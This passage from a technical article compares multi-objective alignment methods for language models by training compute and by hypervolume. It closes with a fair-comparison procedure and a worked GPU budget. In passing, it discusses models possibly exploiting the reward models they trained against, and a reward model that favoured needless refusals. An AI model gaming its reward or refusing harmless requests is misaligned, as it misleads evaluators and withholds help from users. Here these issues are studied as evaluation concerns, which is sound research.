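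| Summaries, three objectives | 21 | 15 | 320 | 170 | 50 | 15 |
| Assistant, three objectives | 21 | 24 | 509 | 277 | 77 | 15 |

Rewards-in-Context took between 3% and 13% of MORLHF's time here. But for a single preference on BeaverTails, MORLHF would take 15 hours (5 for SFT and 10 for PPO), the same as Rewards-in-Context. The search that Evolutionary Soups needs saves more time than it takes only with more than 5 preferences on BeaverTails and more than about 11 on the other tasks.

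All the entries for MORLHF and Rewarded Soups are exact multiples of the time for one run plus 5 hours of SFT. Real run times vary, so Kong and colleagues probably timed one run per task and multiplied. They also list a batch size of 1 for Rewards-in-Context, compared with 8 in the original. Unless several GPUs each processed one example at a time, their version trained on an eighth as many examples in its offline stage, which would understate both the method's compute use and its performance.

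PPO took about 0.8 GPU-seconds per response on a B200 for the assistant task and 1.1 on an A100 for another task, although a B200's peak speed is several times an A100's. One of the tasks also used an extra reward model, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that using peak speeds to convert GPU-hours between GPU models can be far off when training spends most of its time generating tokens one by one.

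In their paper on MODPO, an extension of DPO, Zhou and colleagues report the GPU-hours for training one language model on A100s with LoRA.

| Task | MODPO | MORLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 13.8 ± 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Long answers to factual questions | 9.4 ± 0.2 | 34.0 ± 0.5 | 3.6 |

Both methods train a separate model for each preference, so the ratio is the same for any P. This saving is therefore the easiest of the published ones to interpret, though it is also the smallest. The ratio leaves out the reward models. On the safety task, MODPO first trains a harmlessness model with DPO and uses its probabilities as the reward for the other objective. That model also serves users who care only about harmlessness, so it requires no extra training on a grid that includes this preference. A developer who wanted only one balanced model would have to train both, and the saving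 would fall to a little under twofold if the two trainings take equally long. On the factual questions, Zhou and colleagues reused public reward models.

MODPO uses about a third of the compute of MORLHF per model, but it trains a separate model for each preference. If a preference-conditioned model takes about as long to train as one MORLHF model, it uses less compute than MODPO for four or more preferences.

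### What hypervolume measures

GPU-hours are only half of a comparison, because a method that uses less compute may also produce worse models. Papers often compare Pareto fronts by eye, as Yang and colleagues did. Hypervolume gives a number instead. Suppose a method produces average rewards **r**₁, **r**₂ and so on at the preferences tested, and **z** is a reference point worse than all of them. Each result dominates the box between **z** and itself, and hypervolume is the volume that all these boxes cover together:

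$$\text{HV} = \text{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_i\,[\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{r}_i]\Big)$$

In the invented table of five models from the beginning, the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness were A (9, 3), B (7, 7), C (6, 4), D (3, 8) and E (2, 10). With a reference point of (0, 0), the boxes cover an area of 62. Removing C changes nothing, because B dominates it. With C gone, removing D reduces the area by 1, while removing B reduces it by 16 because B fills the large gap between the extremes.

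The percentages depend on the reference point. Losing B lowers the hypervolume by 26% here, but if the reference point were (−10, −10), the total would be 352 and the same loss would be 5%. So hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable, and "20% more hypervolume" means little by itself. Kong and colleagues rescale all rewards to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point at −0.1 for each. Lee and colleagues put it a tenth of the range below the worst score of any method on each objective, so including one very bad method would shrink the percentage differences among the rest.

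Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get answers that match their preferences. A system that gave its most harmless answers to users who asked for helpfulness, and its most helpful answers to users who asked for harmlessness, would score as well as one that gave both groups what they asked for. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the weighted reward averaged over the grid of eleven preferences. The table gives both, with the standard deviation of the hypervolume over five seeds.

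| Method | Hypervolume, BeaverTails | Average weighted reward, BeaverTails | Hypervolume, summaries | Average weighted reward, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 1.12 | 1.47 ± 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 0.83 | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 1.32 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 0.60 |

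On BeaverTails, where the objectives are harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's lead is many times the variation between seeds. On summaries, it leads Bone Soups in hypervolume by 0.01, far less than the variation between seeds, and comes third in average weighted reward. One measure isn't enough to compare the methods, because Panacea has the lowest hypervolume on summaries but the highest average weighted reward.

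MORLHF has no scores in this table. Lee and colleagues compare it with MAESTRO only in plots, even though the claim of a tenfold saving is based on MORLHF.

### Who wins depends on who is measuring

In the 2024 plots, Rewards-in-Context had a better front than Rewarded Soups on every pair of objectives. In the table above, its hypervolume on BeaverTails is much lower than that of Rewarded Soups, and its weighted reward at its worst preference was 0.02, compared with 0.29 for Rewarded Soups. Kong and colleagues also found Rewarded Soups stronger on BeaverTails, but Gu and colleagues found the opposite.

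The amount of data may explain part of this. Rewards-in-Context has to learn from examples what each combination of scores looks like, so it probably gains more from 160,000 prompts than from the 30,000 or 10,000 in the two BeaverTails tests. Both tests also kept most of the settings Yang and colleagues chose for the larger dataset.

A less flattering explanation is that researchers know their own method best. Five of the comparisons favor the researchers' own method: Rewards-in-Context for Yang and colleagues, MODPO for Zhou and colleagues, MO-ODPO for Gupta and colleagues, ParetoHqD for Gu and colleagues, and MAESTRO for Lee and colleagues. Kong and colleagues rank their Evolutionary Soups first among the methods that can adjust to a preference after training. This can happen without cheating, because researchers publish a method when it beats the alternatives, and they usually work on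 it for months while running the alternatives with default settings.

A method can perform very differently when another group reimplements it. MO-ODPO is the online version of DPO that writes the preference into the prompt. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it, the model gave nearly the same responses at every preference, even though they tried three learning rates, three distributions of preferences and two values of β. Training for four epochs hardly helped. They attribute the failure to their setting rather than the method, noting that they used LoRA on Llama 2 7B, whereas the original trained all the weights of a larger model.

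The MAESTRO paper's comparison with Bone Soups, the strongest baseline, is more careful than most. It trains both methods at three learning rates, and MAESTRO has the better Pareto front at each. However, it leaves out the extrapolation step of Bone Soups, because the published code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set.

### Scoring with different reward models

Most of these scores come from the same reward models that guided training, so a higher score could mean either better answers or better exploitation of the reward. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring each method's existing answers with two new reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets, while the Rewards-in-Context front collapsed and lay well inside those of the reinforcement-learning methods.

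They suggest that a model trained to reproduce particular scores depends most on the particular scorers. That is plausible, but PPO trains against the same reward models and has at least as much opportunity to exploit them. The difference could also come from Rewards-in-Context having no KL penalty, or from requesting scores that almost no training example had.

The collapse is also less surprising given that Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails with the original reward models, so the test may mostly confirm that this run was weak. On the other dataset, Anthropic's dialogues, every method scored worse on harmlessness because the original reward model had favored needless refusals. BeaverTails is the better test because refusing is often the right answer to its prompts.

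Supervised training can pass such a test. Zhou and colleagues trained MODPO and MORLHF on human preferences, then had GPT-4 compare their answers with the SFT model's for harmlessness and GPT-3.5 compare them for helpfulness. MODPO again had the better front. Its loss includes the equivalent of a KL penalty, which fits the idea that staying close to the starting model matters more than whether the loss is supervised.

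### A procedure for a fair comparison

The problems above suggest how a developer could compare methods before committing a large budget:

1. Choose the quality target before training, and measure it with reward models or judges that no method trained on.
2. Record the GPU-hours at which each method first reaches the target.
3. Start every method from the same model, and count all the training that follows, including SFT.
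4. Use the same GPUs, the same inference engine and the same prompts.
5. Give each method the same number of GPU-hours for tuning, and count them.
6. Count the scoring of data, any teacher models, and failed runs.
7. Repeat the final training with at least three seeds.
8. Add the cost of inference for the number of requests expected.

The choice of quality target can change the result of a compute comparison. In the 2026 tests on BeaverTails, Rewards-in-Context never reached the hypervolume of Rewarded Soups, 8.79. If that were the target, the GPU time Rewards-in-Context needs would be unknown, and quoting 20 GPU-hours would be misleading.

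Compute comparisons involving distillation should count the teacher model. In *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, Qiao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. After 40 steps of on-policy distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher and 60 steps of GRPO, the model completed 96.7% of tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 86.6% after 100 steps of GRPO alone. Both runs took 100 steps, but by the usual count a token takes 32 billion operations under GRPO without a reference model and 96 billion in distillation, two thirds of them in the teacher. Qiao and colleagues therefore plot success against GPU-hours that include the teacher's scoring and exclude evaluation. They also warn that faster learning after the distillation warmup doesn't imply lower total compute.

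Inference can use more compute than training. In the table from Kong and colleagues, MOD needs no more training than Rewarded Soups, but it runs every specialist for every token. Assuming Rewards-in-Context had one online round in the 2026 setup, generating and scoring an answer there took about 1.4 A100-seconds. At that speed, a second specialist adds 377 GPU-hours per million answers, more than three times what the whole MORLHF grid used. A modern inference engine might be ten times as fast, but the extra 38 GPU-hours would still be twice what it took to train both specialists.

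### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants to balance two objectives in a model with 7 billion parameters, has 30,000 prompts, and rents A100s. Run times come from the 2026 figures, with 10.5 hours for SFT or for the offline stage of Rewards-in-Context. The developer allows 40 GPU-hours of tuning for each method, enough for about four PPO runs or two full trainings of Rewards-in-Context. The developer also assumes that one PPO run in five fails and must be repeated. The tuning allowance and the failure rate are guesses, though Cheng and colleagues' failed attempts added even more to their total.

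| GPU-hours | MORLHF, one preference | MORLHF, eleven preferences | Rewarded Soups | MAESTRO | Rewards-in-Context, one online round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or offline stage | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Main training | 9.3 | 101.9 | 18.5 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Repeats of failed runs | 2.3 | 25.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Tuning | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| **Total** | **62.1** | **177.9** | **73.6** | **61.7** | **60.1** |

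For eleven preferences, Rewards-in-Context now takes a third of MORLHF's time. For one preference, MORLHF, MAESTRO and Rewards-in-Context take practically the same time. Tuning accounts for about two thirds of each total, so a method that works with its default settings would save more time than one that only trains faster. A developer unsure of the right weights has a further reason to train a conditioned model, because trying another preference then takes a new prompt instead of another training run.

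Testing the methods properly takes more compute than using one of them. Repeating everything except the tuning with three seeds brings the total for the four methods to about 800 GPU-hours at eleven preferences, and MORLHF accounts for more than half of that. Each method must also answer the test prompts for every seed and preference. With 3,000 prompts, that is 33,000 answers per seed of each method, slightly more than a PPO run generates in training. Generating the answers for all seeds and methods adds about 150 GPU-hours. A developer with less compute could drop MORLHF from the comparison or test it at only three preferences.

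The choice between methods with similar totals then depends on their quality scores. Based on the 2026 results, MAESTRO would be the obvious choice, and even Rewarded Soups would be worth its extra 13 or 14 hours over Rewards-in-Context.

On a larger dataset of 160,000 prompts, a MAESTRO run with one pass over the data would take about 48 hours. SFT and an allowance for failures would bring the total before tuning to 70 hours. Rewards-in-Context would still take about 20 hours, because its 20,000 offline steps already cover that many examples. It would therefore need less than a third of the compute of the least compute-intensive reinforcement-learning method. Rewards-in-Context has also had its best results on large datasets of this kind.
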